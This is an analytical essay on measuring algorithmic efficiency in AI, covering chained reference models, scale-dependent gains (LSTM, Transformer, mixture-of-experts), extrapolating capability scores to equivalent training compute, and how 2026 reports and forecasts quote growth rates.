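An analyst who wants a reference near the frontier without restating old results can keep several references and link them. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) does this in a benchmark of how well AI models design machine-learning experiments and draw conclusions from them. Each attempt has a budget of 40 hours on one H100, a data-centre chip. A model's multiplier is the experimental compute that human experts needed to reach a score, divided by what the model needed. The multiplier applies to the compute that research agents use for experiments, not the compute used to train them, but the linking method would work for either.

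When the human experts are the only reference, the scale fails at both ends. If a model's final score is below the experts' first submission, the comparison uses the compute of that first submission however low the model's score is, so very weak models become indistinguishable. If a model beats the experts' best score, the comparison covers only how quickly it reached that score, and any later improvement has no effect.

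Jaffe and Sherburn use three references: GPT-4, the human experts and Anthropic's Opus 5.0. They compare each model with the reference closest to it in release date, and they assign the experts Opus 4.8's release date. A reference's compute at a given score is the least that any of its runs needed to reach that score.

Models that can be measured against both references link the two. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one such model has a multiplier of 0.9 relative to the experts and 0.6 relative to Opus 5.0. Dividing the first multiplier by the second cancels the model's own compute, so Opus 5.0 is 1.5 times as efficient as the experts at that score. A newer model with a multiplier of 2 relative to Opus 5.0 then has a multiplier of 3 relative to the experts. To calculate the actual link for each task, Jaffe and Sherburn take the geometric mean of the ratio of the two multipliers, using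 only models whose multipliers are between 0.05 and 3 relative to both references.

Each new reference extends the scale by adding a link at the end, without changing the earlier links. On this scale, the multipliers relative to the experts are 0.03 for GPT-4 and 2.3 for Opus 5.5.

The weak point is the assumption that the ratio between two references is the same at every score. Each bridging model gives the ratio only at its own final score, and the average of these ratios is then applied at all other scores. The ratio also varies up to ninefold between tasks, so each task has its own. The published intervals account for error in the estimated ratios, but not for the choice of references and bridging models.

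Jaffe and Sherburn tested how the chain affects their main trend, the doubling time of the frontier multiplier since December 2025. They compared every model directly with the experts, linked the references through every model, and moved the limits for bridging models. The median doubling time stayed between 2.5 and 3.0 months. This is good evidence that the chain didn't create the recent trend, but weaker support for the multipliers of much older models, where the direct comparison with experts works badly.

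### When the links multiply correctly

Let *F*_A(*S*) be the compute that recipe A needs for score *S*, and likewise for B and C. If an analyst measures both links at the same score, B's compute cancels:

$$\frac{F_A(S)}{F_B(S)}\times\frac{F_B(S)}{F_C(S)}=\frac{F_A(S)}{F_C(S)}$$

The product is exact for curves of any shape if both links use the same score. Otherwise, B's compute takes two different values, which don't cancel. In the following invented example, the newer recipes save more compute at the higher score.

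| | Compute for A | Compute for B | Compute for C | A to B | B to C | A to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score 1 | 10²⁴ | 10²³·⁵ | 10²³ | 3.2× | 3.2× | 10× |
| Score 2 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁵ | 10²⁴ | 10× | 10× | 100× |

Multiplying the links along either row gives the correct ratio of A to C, 10× at score 1 and 100× at score 2. But suppose someone compares A with B at score 1, and later compares B with C at score 2. The product is 3.2 × 10, or about 32×, which is wrong at both scores. (If log compute rises in a straight line with score, 32× is correct halfway between them, where nobody took a measurement.)

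A chain of comparisons along the frontier tends to mix scores in this way, because each new pair of recipes is usually compared at a higher score than the last. Using 32× as A's disadvantage at score 2 would give an estimate of 3.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for A, but A needs 10²⁶ FLOP.

Measuring links at different scores does no harm if the ratio between each pair of recipes is the same at every score, as it is when their lines are parallel. Otherwise, the analyst has to measure every link at one common score. This gets harder as the chain grows, because a score high enough to distinguish the newest recipes may be far beyond what the oldest could reach at an affordable scale.

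## Improvements that grow with scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* used training experiments to test whether new recipes save the same proportion of compute at every scale. It found that replacing the LSTM with the Transformer is an exception, because the proportion saved grows with compute. The paper concludes that a growth rate for algorithmic efficiency has no meaning without a stated reference, because the same series of models can improve rapidly relative to one reference and not at all relative to another.

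The experiments measure pretraining loss (the model's average error in predicting the next token), not a capability index. Some of this loss is irreducible because nobody can predict text perfectly. The researchers put the irreducible part at 1.9 and subtract it to get the losses given below.

### The argument

The paper's reasoning can be set out in five steps:

1. The compute saved by switching from one training method to another can depend on how much compute is used.
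2. Developers train their leading models with exponentially more compute each year.
3. A series of models made with one unchanged method therefore becomes more efficient every year relative to a reference that scales less well.
4. The same series gains nothing relative to a reference that scales equally well.
5. The growth rate therefore describes a series together with a reference, and a high rate relative to an old method doesn't guarantee any progress relative to current models.

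Most of the weight rests on the claim that savings depend on compute, since references with parallel lines all give the same growth rate.

### What the experiments found

The researchers trained Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million, using the same web text and the same way of splitting it into tokens. By the usual shortcut of six operations per parameter per token, the largest Transformer took about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. For each design, they fitted a power law to the lowest loss reached at each amount of compute:

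$$\ell = A\,F^{-\alpha}$$

Here ℓ is the loss above 1.9, *F* is training compute, and the exponent α sets how quickly loss falls.

| Design | Exponent α | Coefficient *A* | Fall in loss per tenfold compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern Transformer | 0.093 | 86.2 | 19% |
| Older Transformer | 0.089 | 74.9 | 19% |
| LSTM | 0.067 | 39.7 | 14% |

The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern Transformer to reach a loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach a loss of 2.5. This ratio grew 3.7-fold, close to the growth the exponents predict, which is (3.4/2.5)^(1/0.067 − 1/0.093), or about 3.6-fold.

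Setting the two losses equal gives the Transformer's multiplier relative to the LSTM when the Transformer uses compute *F*:

$$M(F)=\left(\frac{A_L}{A_T}\right)^{1/\alpha_L}F^{\,\alpha_T/\alpha_L-1}$$

The exponent of *F* is 0.093/0.067 − 1, or about 0.39. Every tenfold increase in compute therefore multiplies *M* by about 2.4, even though the method does not change. The fitted curves give a multiplier of about 15 at 10¹⁶ FLOP, 90 at 10¹⁸ and 3,000 at 10²², although rounding in the published exponents could change the last figure by a factor of two.

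By contrast, the older Transformer has almost the same exponent as the modern one, although it reverses four improvements made since 2017, including changes to the activation function and to how the network encodes word order. Together, the four improvements reduced the training compute needed by a factor of only 1.33. Removing them one at a time and multiplying the measured savings gives a factor of 3.55, so a chained reference built from single-component tests would overstate the total even with parallel lines.

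### One series of models, three references

The paper's main example is a series of modern Transformers that all use a mixture of experts. This design replaces some of the network's layers with many smaller networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. The model can therefore have many parameters but use only some of them on each token, unlike a standard "dense" Transformer, which uses them all. Each model is trained with more compute than the last, and nothing else about the training method improves.

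The multiplier of this series grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays at 2 relative to dense Transformers. After five years, an analyst using LSTMs as the reference would report an 11-fold improvement in efficiency, while one using dense Transformers would report none.

The 63% is roughly what the formula for *M* predicts. If compute grows 4.1-fold a year, the published exponents for the modern Transformer and the LSTM give 73%, and the older Transformer's exponent gives 59%. The argument works equally well with any of these figures.

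The paper also considers a reference model that falls between the other two in time, a Transformer that divides its compute badly between parameters and data. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most additional compute into larger models. Under their rule, a developer with ten times as much compute would use 5.4 times as many parameters and only 1.9 times as much data. DeepMind's Chinchilla study showed in 2022 that parameters and data should grow at about the same rate.

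At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the two rules give hardly different model sizes, about 270 million parameters under Kaplan's and 230 million under Chinchilla's. At 10²⁴ FLOP, Kaplan's rule gives 1.2 trillion parameters and 140 billion tokens, while Chinchilla's gives about 40 billion parameters and 4 trillion tokens.

The researchers derived the saving from an equation for loss that the Chinchilla study had fitted. If a model trained by Kaplan's rule uses compute *F*, Chinchilla's rule reaches the same loss with *F*/*G*(*F*), where

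$$G(F)=1.85\times10^{-20}\,F\left(\frac{28737.9}{F^{0.2482}}+\frac{20.337}{F^{0.0756}}\right)^{6.512}$$

The first term in the brackets is the loss from having too few parameters, and the second is the loss from having too little data. The second falls very slowly because Kaplan's rule adds so little data. The next table evaluates this formula, and its last column shows how fast the multiplier would be growing at each point if the newer models' compute grew 4.1-fold a year.

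| Compute under Kaplan's rule | Saving from Chinchilla's rule | Yearly change in the multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ FLOP | 2.6× | −27% |
| 10¹⁸ FLOP | 1.1× | −10% |
| 10²⁰ FLOP | 1.2× | +24% |
| 10²² FLOP | 3.4× | +84% |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 18× | +160% |

This reference gives no single growth rate. Measured against it, the same unchanged method seems to lose efficiency at first and later to gain it faster than it does relative to the LSTM. The figures at the bottom are the least certain, because they assume a developer who kept following Kaplan's rule to extremes. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that abandoning the rule reduced the compute needed by only a factor of two to four at the scale of the largest models of that time.

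Growth relative to the LSTM would also stop if compute stopped growing. As an illustration, Forethought's essay on scale-dependent algorithms gives a total gain between 2017 and 2025 of 21,400-fold at the compute of leading models, but 155-fold at a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP. These figures come from the first version of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which gave a 6,930-fold gain from 2012 to 2023. The current version gives 3,360-fold for that period, so the difference between the gains at growing and constant compute is more reliable than either number.

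### How far the LSTM result can be trusted

The largest experiments used around 10¹⁷ FLOP, and the estimate for 2023 extends the curves to about 10²² FLOP. This extrapolation is why the total of 3,360 has a wide range, from 485 to 35,860.

The yearly growth rate is less sensitive to the gap between the exponents. If the LSTM's exponent stays at 0.067 and the gap shrinks by 25%, the formula gives growth of about 51% a year instead of 73%. If the gap widens by 25%, the formula gives 98%. Growth would fall to zero only if the gap disappeared.

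Poor tuning could explain part of the gap, since researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and have published little about scaling LSTMs. Older LSTM recipes used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found that turning dropout off lowered a small LSTM's total loss from 6.5 to 5.9. On the fitted LSTM curve, the same improvement would take about eight times as much compute.

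Another discovery like this would shrink the LSTM's disadvantage, but it would change the growth rate only if its benefit also varied with scale. The researchers found that a two-layer LSTM did worse than the one-layer version at every size, and that changing the assumed irreducible loss had little effect on the exponents.

Earlier studies cited in the paper had mixed results. Droppo and Elibol found in 2021 that Transformers also improved faster with scale than LSTMs on speech. Bansal and colleagues compared several Transformer designs in 2022, including an LSTM hybrid, and found little difference in how they improved with more data. The hybrid is a weaker test, though, because part of it was a Transformer.

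Data on past models can't settle whether progress came from a steady stream of inventions or from a few whose benefits grow with scale, either. In 2024, Ho and colleagues used data on about 230 language models and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved roughly every eight months. Their preferred equation keeps the scaling exponents fixed, so it attributes progress to the passage of time. But versions with different or changing exponents predicted held-out results almost as well, with an R² of 0.88 to 0.91 compared with about 0.91.

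On balance, there is good evidence that the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with scale within the range of the experiments. The size of the advantage at 10²² FLOP is much less certain, and nobody is likely to train an LSTM with that much compute to measure it.

### The mixture-of-experts gain may grow too

The 0% in the main example depends on mixture-of-experts models having a constant twofold advantage over dense ones. The researchers took this figure from earlier comparisons, most of which found a saving of twofold or less. They didn't measure it themselves, and they left the effect of scale to future work. In its essay, Forethought argues that this advantage also grows with scale, and cites two studies that compared the designs at several scales.

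In *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024) ran more than 100 experiments on models with up to 3.7 billion total parameters, varying expert size, model size and the amount of data. By their fitted equation, a mixture-of-experts model trained with 10²⁰ FLOP matches a dense model trained with 20 times as much compute. At 10²⁵ FLOP, the dense model needs more than 40 times as much. Part of this growth comes from using smaller and more numerous experts, which work better at larger budgets. The twofold figure assumes a constant number of experts.

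Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, kept the design the same and still found an advantage that grew with compute. They worked out good training settings for each type of model at each budget, then compared the designs at budgets from about 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, training over 300 models in all. For a design that uses about 3% of its experts on each token, their equation predicts an advantage of just over sevenfold at 10²² FLOP.

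The table below compares the three views. The growth rates assume that compute rises 4.1-fold a year. The entries for Tian and colleagues are calculated from their fitted equation, assuming its logarithm of compute is base ten, which reproduces their sevenfold figure.

| Source | Advantage at 10²⁰ FLOP | Advantage at 10²⁵ FLOP | Yearly growth relative to dense models |
|---|---|---|---|
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 2× | 2× | 0% |
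| Krajewski and colleagues | 20× | 40× | 9% |
| Tian and colleagues | 5× | 14× | 15% |

The two studies disagree much more about the size of the advantage than about its growth. Tian and colleagues attribute the difference partly to their more careful tuning and partly to the other group's baseline, which activates a smaller share of its experts. Both entries for 10²⁵ FLOP are far outside the range of the experiments.

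Tian and colleagues also tested their prediction on a larger pair of models, a mixture-of-experts model that used 0.85 billion parameters per token and a dense model with 6.1 billion. After training on the same trillion tokens, the two had nearly equal losses, and the mixture-of-experts model had a slightly higher benchmark average, 45.5 against 44.0. This supports an advantage of about sevenfold at that scale. A single pair can't show whether the advantage grows with scale, so the evidence for growth comes from the smaller runs.

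Clark and colleagues concluded in 2022 that the advantage of mixture-of-experts models over dense models instead shrinks with scale and eventually disappears, but they trained every model on the same amount of data. Mixture-of-experts models do best with more data and less computation per token than dense models, so a fixed dataset limits them as they get larger. Krajewski and colleagues and Tian and colleagues both give this explanation, which is convincing because both groups found a growing advantage when they let the amount of data vary.

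*Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) examines theoretically when adding experts mainly changes the constants in a scaling law and leaves the exponents alone. Under those conditions, the advantage should stay constant as scale grows, and the 0% would be correct.

If the advantage does grow, the example needs new numbers, but the two references would still give very different rates. Growth relative to dense models would be around 9% to 15% a year. Growth relative to LSTMs would rise from 63% to somewhere between 80% and 100%, because the series would gain on dense Transformers while dense Transformers gained on LSTMs. An analyst can return the growth rate to zero by using the mixture-of-experts recipe itself as the reference, since a series made with one recipe always has a multiplier of one relative to that recipe.

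### From loss to a capability index

Converting performance into compute only requires knowing when two models perform equally well. If a model's index score depended only on its pretraining loss, two models with equal losses would have equal scores, and the multipliers in this section would apply to the index unchanged.

Models with the same loss can have different abilities. In the pair that Tian and colleagues trained, the dense model scored 48% on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, while the mixture-of-experts model scored 36%, even though the latter had the higher overall average. Developers also improve scores after pretraining, and nobody has measured how most of those gains vary with scale. In its essay, Forethought suggests that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, the main method behind reasoning models, works poorly below a certain scale,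 because a model must sometimes succeed before training can reward its successes. Forethought considers this likely but unproven. It also cites a study with the opposite pattern, in which filtering the training data helped at small amounts of compute but did harm at large ones.

On an index, an improvement that grows with scale would appear as a steeper slope. Suppose the reference has slope *k*, a newer recipe has slope *k*′, and developers keep using the newer recipe while compute grows by a factor *g* each year. The multiplier then changes each year by a factor of

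$$g^{\,k'/k-1}$$

This formula is the same as the one for the LSTM and the Transformer, with slopes in place of exponents. The next table shows the results for the average Llama slope of 0.168, with compute growing 4.5-fold a year.

| Slope of the newer recipe | Yearly change in the multiplier with no new methods |
|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.65× |
| 0.168 | 1× |
| 0.20 | 1.3× |
| 0.25 | 2.1× |
| 0.37 | 6× |

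A single recipe with a slope of 0.37 would therefore produce Ho and colleagues' entire central estimate of sixfold a year, without any improvement after its introduction. This probably doesn't explain the full gain, because none of the families they measured has a slope above about 0.20. A slope of 0.20 would account for a factor of 1.3 a year, leaving a factor of about 4.5 for other improvements. The newest Llama family has the shallowest slope, and for that family the conversion would understate progress.

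Even a modest change in slope makes a large difference in efficiency between small and frontier models. A recipe with a slope of 0.20 that is twice as efficient as the Llama reference at 10²¹ FLOP would be nearly 12 times as efficient at 10²⁵ FLOP.

Ho and colleagues describe testing for this by measuring how much scores improve at a fixed amount of compute, then repeating the measurement at a very different amount. If new recipes raise only the intercept, scores should rise equally at 10²¹ and 10²⁵ FLOP. If the slope also rose from 0.168 to 0.20, scores would rise 0.29 points more at 10²⁵ FLOP than at 10²¹, about as much as better recipes add in a year.

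An effect that large should be visible in good data, but the group didn't have suitable models to compare. Nearly all models near the frontier use a great deal of compute, and many of the best small models are distilled, which raises their scores for a different reason. The yearly gains the group observed at similar amounts of compute also varied enough to hide the effect. A developer could run a cleaner test by training small and medium-sized models with each year's recipe, without distillation, and checking whether the newer recipe's lead grows with size.

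## Models the reference family cannot reach

GPT-4 scores 126 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The Llama 3.1 models with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters score 125 and 129, so GPT-4's equivalent in Llama 3.1 compute, about 10²⁵ FLOP, lies between the training compute of two existing models. Meta could check this estimate by training another Llama 3.1 model with that much compute.

Every record-holder since mid-2024 scores above every model in the reference family. For these models, equivalent compute is a prediction about a training run that nobody has done, using a recipe that developers have since replaced. Such a run might need far more compute than the line predicts or never reach the score.

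### Putting slope and score on one scale

Ho and colleagues give a slope of 0.12 for LLaMA 3.1 in points of their original index, while current scores are in ECI points. One original point equals about 23.8 ECI points, so the slope becomes 2.86 ECI points per unit of log compute.

The compute ratio comes out absurd if the score gap and the number it is divided by are on different scales. Claude Fable 5.2, which has the highest score, 174, is 45 points above the largest Llama 3.1 model. Dividing 45 by 0.12 and exponentiating gives a compute ratio of about 10¹⁶³. The opposite mistake, dividing the gap in original points (1.89) by 2.86, gives a ratio of less than 2. With both numbers on the same scale, the ratio is about 7 million.

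It doesn't matter which scale an analyst uses, provided the scores and the reference line share it. Suppose someone stretches the index by a factor *p* and shifts it by *q*, so that every score *S* becomes *pS* + *q*. Refitting the reference line to the new scores turns its slope into *pk* and its intercept into *pb* + *q*. The logarithm of equivalent compute is then

$$\frac{(pS+q)-(pb+q)}{pk}=\frac{S-b}{k}$$

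which is what it was before. Changing the anchor benchmark is a change of this kind. If a benchmark with difficulty *D* and slope α replaced WinoGrande as the anchor, each capability *C* would become α(*C* − *D*), and the reference slope would become α*k*. (In practice the numbers might move slightly, because Ho and colleagues' fit includes a small penalty on large parameter values, and the size of that penalty depends on the scale.)

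### When the scores themselves change

Epoch AI fits all the scores together, so new results for one model can change the scores of others, and an update to the index can do more than stretch and shift the scale. GPT-5.2 scored 152.0 in Epoch AI's December 2025 data and 153.3 in the September 2026 data, and a later page, Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2*, gives 155. GPT-5 stayed at 150 because Epoch AI holds its score fixed to set the scale. Using the converted average of the three Llama families, 4.0 ECI points per unit of log compute, GPT-5.2's lead over GPT-5 is equivalent to a factor of 1.7 in compute in the December data, 2.3 in the September data and 3.5 on the later page.

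Score gaps within the reference families also changed between the same December and September data. The gap between the smallest and largest models in the original LLaMA family shrank by 22%, from 17.5 points to 13.7, while the gap in Llama 3.1 grew by 11%, from 12.3 to 13.6. A simple rescaling would have changed both gaps by the same proportion. Part of the difference may arise because the December fit includes models from before 2023, but the effect on a conversion is large either way. For a fixed score gap, a 22% lower slope raises the implied compute ratio from 1,000 to nearly 7,000. An analyst who takes the slope from one edition of the index and the scores from another therefore risks errors of this size, even after converting the units.

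Fitting the slope to current scores avoids this. Epoch AI puts the training compute of Llama 3.1-405B at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which implies about 15.6 trillion tokens of text. If Meta trained the 8- and 70-billion-parameter models on the same amount, they required about 7.5 × 10²³ and 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A line through the three models' September scores has a slope of 3.52, compared with 2.86 from the conversion. The conversion factor may be wrong for scores this low, and Ho and colleagues also had four models in this family.

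### How far the line has to go

The next table extends the line from Llama 3.1-405B to Fable 5.2. Epoch AI's *Llama 3.1-405B* shows the same 45-point gap, with the model at 128 points and the best score at 173.

| Slope | ECI points per unit of log compute | Multiple of Llama 3.1-405B's compute | Equivalent compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1, converted | 2.86 | 7 million | 3 × 10³² |
| Llama 3.1, current scores | 3.52 | 360,000 | 1.4 × 10³¹ |
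| Average of three families, converted | 4.00 | 77,000 | 3 × 10³⁰ |
| LLaMA 2, converted | 4.76 | 13,000 | 5 × 10²⁹ |

For comparison, Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The second row's training run would be 27,000 times larger.

The three Llama 3.1 models cover a 51-fold range of compute and 13.6 points. The line extends beyond them by more than three times that range, in both points and log compute. Even if the line stays straight, a slope 10% too low would make the equivalent compute about four times too high.

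Meta probably could not scale the recipe that far. If it scaled parameters and text equally, a run with 360,000 times the compute would have about 240 trillion parameters and 9 quadrillion tokens, 600 times the text used to train Llama 3.1-405B. That much usable text probably does not exist. Meta would have to repeat its data many times or generate more with other models, and either would change the recipe, which is supposed to stay fixed.

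### A reference that levels off

A straight line reaches every score eventually, but a real training recipe might not. Suppose the reference approaches a maximum score as compute grows:

$$S=S_{\max}-B\,F^{-\beta}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad F_{\text{eq}}=\left(\frac{B}{S_{\max}-S}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

As *S* approaches the maximum, the equivalent compute grows without limit. At or above the maximum, no amount of compute matches the score, so the multiplier is undefined. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* informally describes such scores as requiring infinite compute.

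The Llama 3.1 scores are consistent with a ceiling. The family gains 4.7 points per unit of log compute from 8 to 70 billion parameters, but only 2.0 from 70 to 405 billion. A curve of the form above passes through all three scores if its maximum is 132. On that curve, a score of 131 takes about 12 times the compute of Llama 3.1-405B, compared with 1.8 times on the straight line. GPT-4.5, at 137.6, is above the maximum and so has no compute equivalent, and neither does any later model that scores as high.

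This is weak evidence for a ceiling, because a curve with three free parameters can bend to fit three points. The 90% interval for Llama 3.1-405B alone runs from 124.7 to 130.8, and errors of that size in the three scores could produce the bend. But the same data can't rule a ceiling out, so Fable 5.2's equivalent compute could be 10³¹ FLOP or undefined.

A ceiling on the reference family's scores would also distort growth rates before it made them undefined. Near the ceiling, the reference models would need more compute for each further point than for the last, so steady progress at the frontier would look as if efficiency were improving faster and faster.

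### Bounds that need no line

An analyst can still put a lower limit on the multiplier of a model that scores above 129 without extrapolating. If the family's scores rise with compute, its recipe needs more than 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to exceed 129, so the limit is 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP divided by the higher-scoring model's training compute. The limit holds even if the family's scores level off, because then no amount of compute would be enough for the recipe to match that model.

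The table compares these limits with estimates from the line with a slope of 3.52. The scores are from September 2026 and the compute figures are Epoch AI's.

| Model | ECI | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiplier is at least | Multiplier from the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 133.1 | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 11 | 36 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 139.7 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 9.5 | 200 |
| Grok 4 | 146.9 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 0.08 | 12 |
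| GPT-5 | 150.0 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 0.6 | 230 |

The limits are useful for the two DeepSeek models, which beat Llama 3.1-405B with about a tenth of its compute. They provide almost no information about Grok 4 and GPT-5, which used more compute than any Llama 3.1 model. For the largest models, nearly all of the multiplier comes from the extrapolation.

### Reasoning models

Current frontier models get part of their scores from reinforcement learning and long chains of reasoning. Extending the Llama 3.1 line adds neither, so the conversion assumes that enough extra training of the old kind would make up for their absence.

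*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites a 2025 estimate by Ho and Berg that the shift to reasoning models was worth about 10 times as much pretraining compute, and adds that reasoning models cost much more to run. Epoch AI's September 2026 scores allow a rough check of this estimate. The table below uses three of the slopes above to convert several score gaps between reasoning and non-reasoning models into compute ratios.

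| Comparison | Gap (ECI points) | Slope 2.86 | Slope 3.52 | Slope 4.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier trends, September 2024 | 4.7 | 5× | 4× | 3× |
| Frontier trends, February 2025 | 8.3 | 18× | 10× | 8× |
| DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 | 6.6 | 10× | 7× | 5× |
| Qwen3-235B, July 2025 Instruct and Thinking versions | 5.7 | 7× | 5× | 4× |

Ho and Berg's figure is towards the top of this range. It also describes only one point in time, and the gap between the two trends grew by more than three points in under six months. Epoch AI classes every model after February 2025 as a reasoning model, so its data can't show how far the gap would have widened since.

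The DeepSeek pair is the most informative, because Epoch AI's compute estimate for R1 starts from the same pretraining as V3. R1 came out less than a month after V3 and took about 18% more compute in total. Its multiplier of 200 relative to Llama 3.1 is the product of V3's multiplier of 36 and a further 5.5 for the step to reasoning. An analyst who wants to know how much pretraining has improved should use the 36. The 200 also includes the gain from reasoning, and it depends on the assumption that a bigger Llama 3.1 could have matched R1 without learning to reason at length.

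A better test would apply a current reasoning recipe to Llama 3.1 models of several sizes and fit a new line to their scores. The remaining gap to the frontier would then reflect other improvements. The new line would be a different reference, since it would combine old pretraining with new post-training.

Longer answers cause a separate problem, because training compute doesn't include the compute spent on answering. Epoch AI's December 2025 scores are for particular settings, such as GPT-5 at high effort and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 59,000 tokens of thinking. If the same model scored lower at a lower-effort setting, its equivalent compute and multiplier would fall too, even though its training was the same. Multipliers for reasoning models should therefore be reported with the setting used.

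Uncertainty about the amount of reinforcement learning matters much less. For Kimi K2 Thinking, Epoch AI assumed that the additional training took between 1% and 100% as much compute as training the original model. Across that range, total compute varies only from 3 × 10²⁴ to 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a factor of two.

### Compute spent on other models

Leaving out the unrecorded compute behind a distilled model can cause a larger error. Suppose a distilled model (the student) took 10²⁴ FLOP to train and the larger model it learned from (the teacher) took 10²⁶. Counting all of the teacher's compute toward the student would divide the student's multiplier by 101. If the developer used the teacher for ten such students and split its compute equally among them, the divisor would be 11. No share is obviously correct, particularly when the developer would have trained the teacher anyway.

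Generating synthetic data takes compute, even if the teacher model's own training is not counted. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token. About two of these are for running the model forwards, which is also what generating a token takes. If the teacher has ten times as many active parameters as the student, generating each token therefore takes about 20 operations per student parameter, and training the student on it takes about six. If all the training text were synthetic and the student saw it once, the total would be more than four times the recorded compute, which covers only the student's training. Discarding poor outputs would raise the total further.

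Outsiders can rarely make these corrections, because developers usually don't say whether a larger or more expensive model was involved in training. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is an exception. Epoch AI's notes on it quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that no such model was involved.

The denominator can also be circular. In the same notes, the compute estimates for GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus come from the models' benchmark scores. Such an estimate already assumes a relation between score and compute, so dividing equivalent compute by it reveals little about the model's efficiency. Epoch AI leaves these two estimates out of its main compute column, and anyone calculating multipliers should leave them out too.

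### Moving to a newer family

Choosing a newer reference family would shorten the extrapolation. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 models, from February 2026, already reason at length, and the larger of the two in the September data scores 147, so the gap to Fable 5.2 falls from 45 points to 27. With the average Llama slope of 4.0, the extrapolation shrinks from a factor of 77,000 to about 800.

But the newer family may have a different slope, so a reference that is closer in score is not necessarily closer in compute. The two Qwen 3.5 models use 17 billion and 3 billion parameters per token and score only 3.2 points apart. If Alibaba trained them on the same amount of text, the slope is about 1.85, and reaching Fable 5.2 would take about 2 million times the larger model's compute, a longer extrapolation than Llama 3.1's 360,000. Two models are far too few to establish a slope, though, and distillation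 of the smaller one could explain the narrow gap.

A newer reference also changes what the multiplier includes. DeepSeek-R1's multiplier relative to Llama 3.1 includes the gain from its reasoning training, but most of that gain would drop out if the reference family already had such training. A time series that switched references in 2025 would show a sudden drop in multipliers unless the analyst linked the two families, as in a chained reference.

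Linking the two families requires a score that both reach, but the highest Llama 3.1 score is 129 and the smaller Qwen 3.5 model scores 144. To link them without extrapolation, we would need scores for much smaller models trained with the Qwen 3.5 recipe, preferably without distillation.

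## Using growth rates that rest on different references

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) opens with three published figures for large language models. Epoch AI found that the training compute needed for a fixed performance halves about every 8 months, Anthropic's Dario Amodei guessed at a gain of about 4× a year, and an analysis of open models' prices gave about 3× a year. The halving times are similar, at about 8, 6 and 7½ months, but the first and last measure different quantities. The first is for the compute used to train a model, and the last is for the cost of running one after removing the effect of cheaper hardware, so the two can be similar without either being evidence for the other.

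Readers who see only a rate such as 3× a year can't tell which models were compared. Four publications from 2026 use these rates for quite different purposes.

### How reports and forecasts quote the rates

In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues put past progress at 2× to 6× a year and project the same range to 2030. Their source is a 2024 study, evidently the one in which Ho and colleagues fitted a time trend to about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023. That study uses the whole pool as its reference, measures error in predicting text, and excludes gains from post-training. The range covers the statistical uncertainty around the study's central figure of 3×, but not the disagreement between methods. It may also be too narrow for the study itself. In Epoch AI's newsletter, the same month as the report, Anson Ho gave the study's estimate an interval of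 1.5× to 64× after a recalculation with updated data.

The choice is defensible for a rough projection of how fast pretraining methods improve, but it suits another use in the same chapter less well. Bengio and colleagues warn regulators that, at the upper bound of current estimates, models could reach equivalent capabilities with 10 to 100 times less compute by 2030. This warning concerns the model that needs the least compute to reach a fixed level of capability, and most estimates for that are faster. The warning also doesn't match their own upper bound of 6× a year, which compounds to about 1,300× over four years. A gain of 10 to 100 times over four years is only 1.8× to 3.2× a year.

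*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), which examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development, cites growth rates from 3× to 60× a year. The low end comes from the 2024 study, and the high end is Scher's weighted mean for the models that reach fixed scores with the least training compute. The third source, Ho's newsletter, gives a best guess of 10×. The range is wide partly because the estimates are uncertain and partly because it combines different quantities. Its geometric midpoint, about 13×, therefore doesn't estimate any particular quantity.

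Barnett worries that falling compute requirements will let developers train dangerous models below a legal limit, and eventually on small, unmonitored clusters. For a capability that some model already has, a high-end estimate is appropriate, though Scher's median of 16× is safer than the mean. But Barnett wants governments to stop anyone from training a catastrophically dangerous model. If they succeed, followers will have no such model to copy, and part of the catch-up rate will no longer apply.

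*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on AI progress beyond human level, cites the Rosetta Stone paper's estimate of 6× a year. That estimate uses the average slope of three Llama families as its reference and tracks the highest-scoring models that are not distilled. For its own projection, the report uses 3× as a conservative choice. It multiplies this by 1.5 for cheaper hardware and 2.5 for growing investment, rounds the product down to 10× a year, and gets a factor of 10¹⁰ over a decade. Using 6× instead of 3× would multiply a ten-year total by 1,024.

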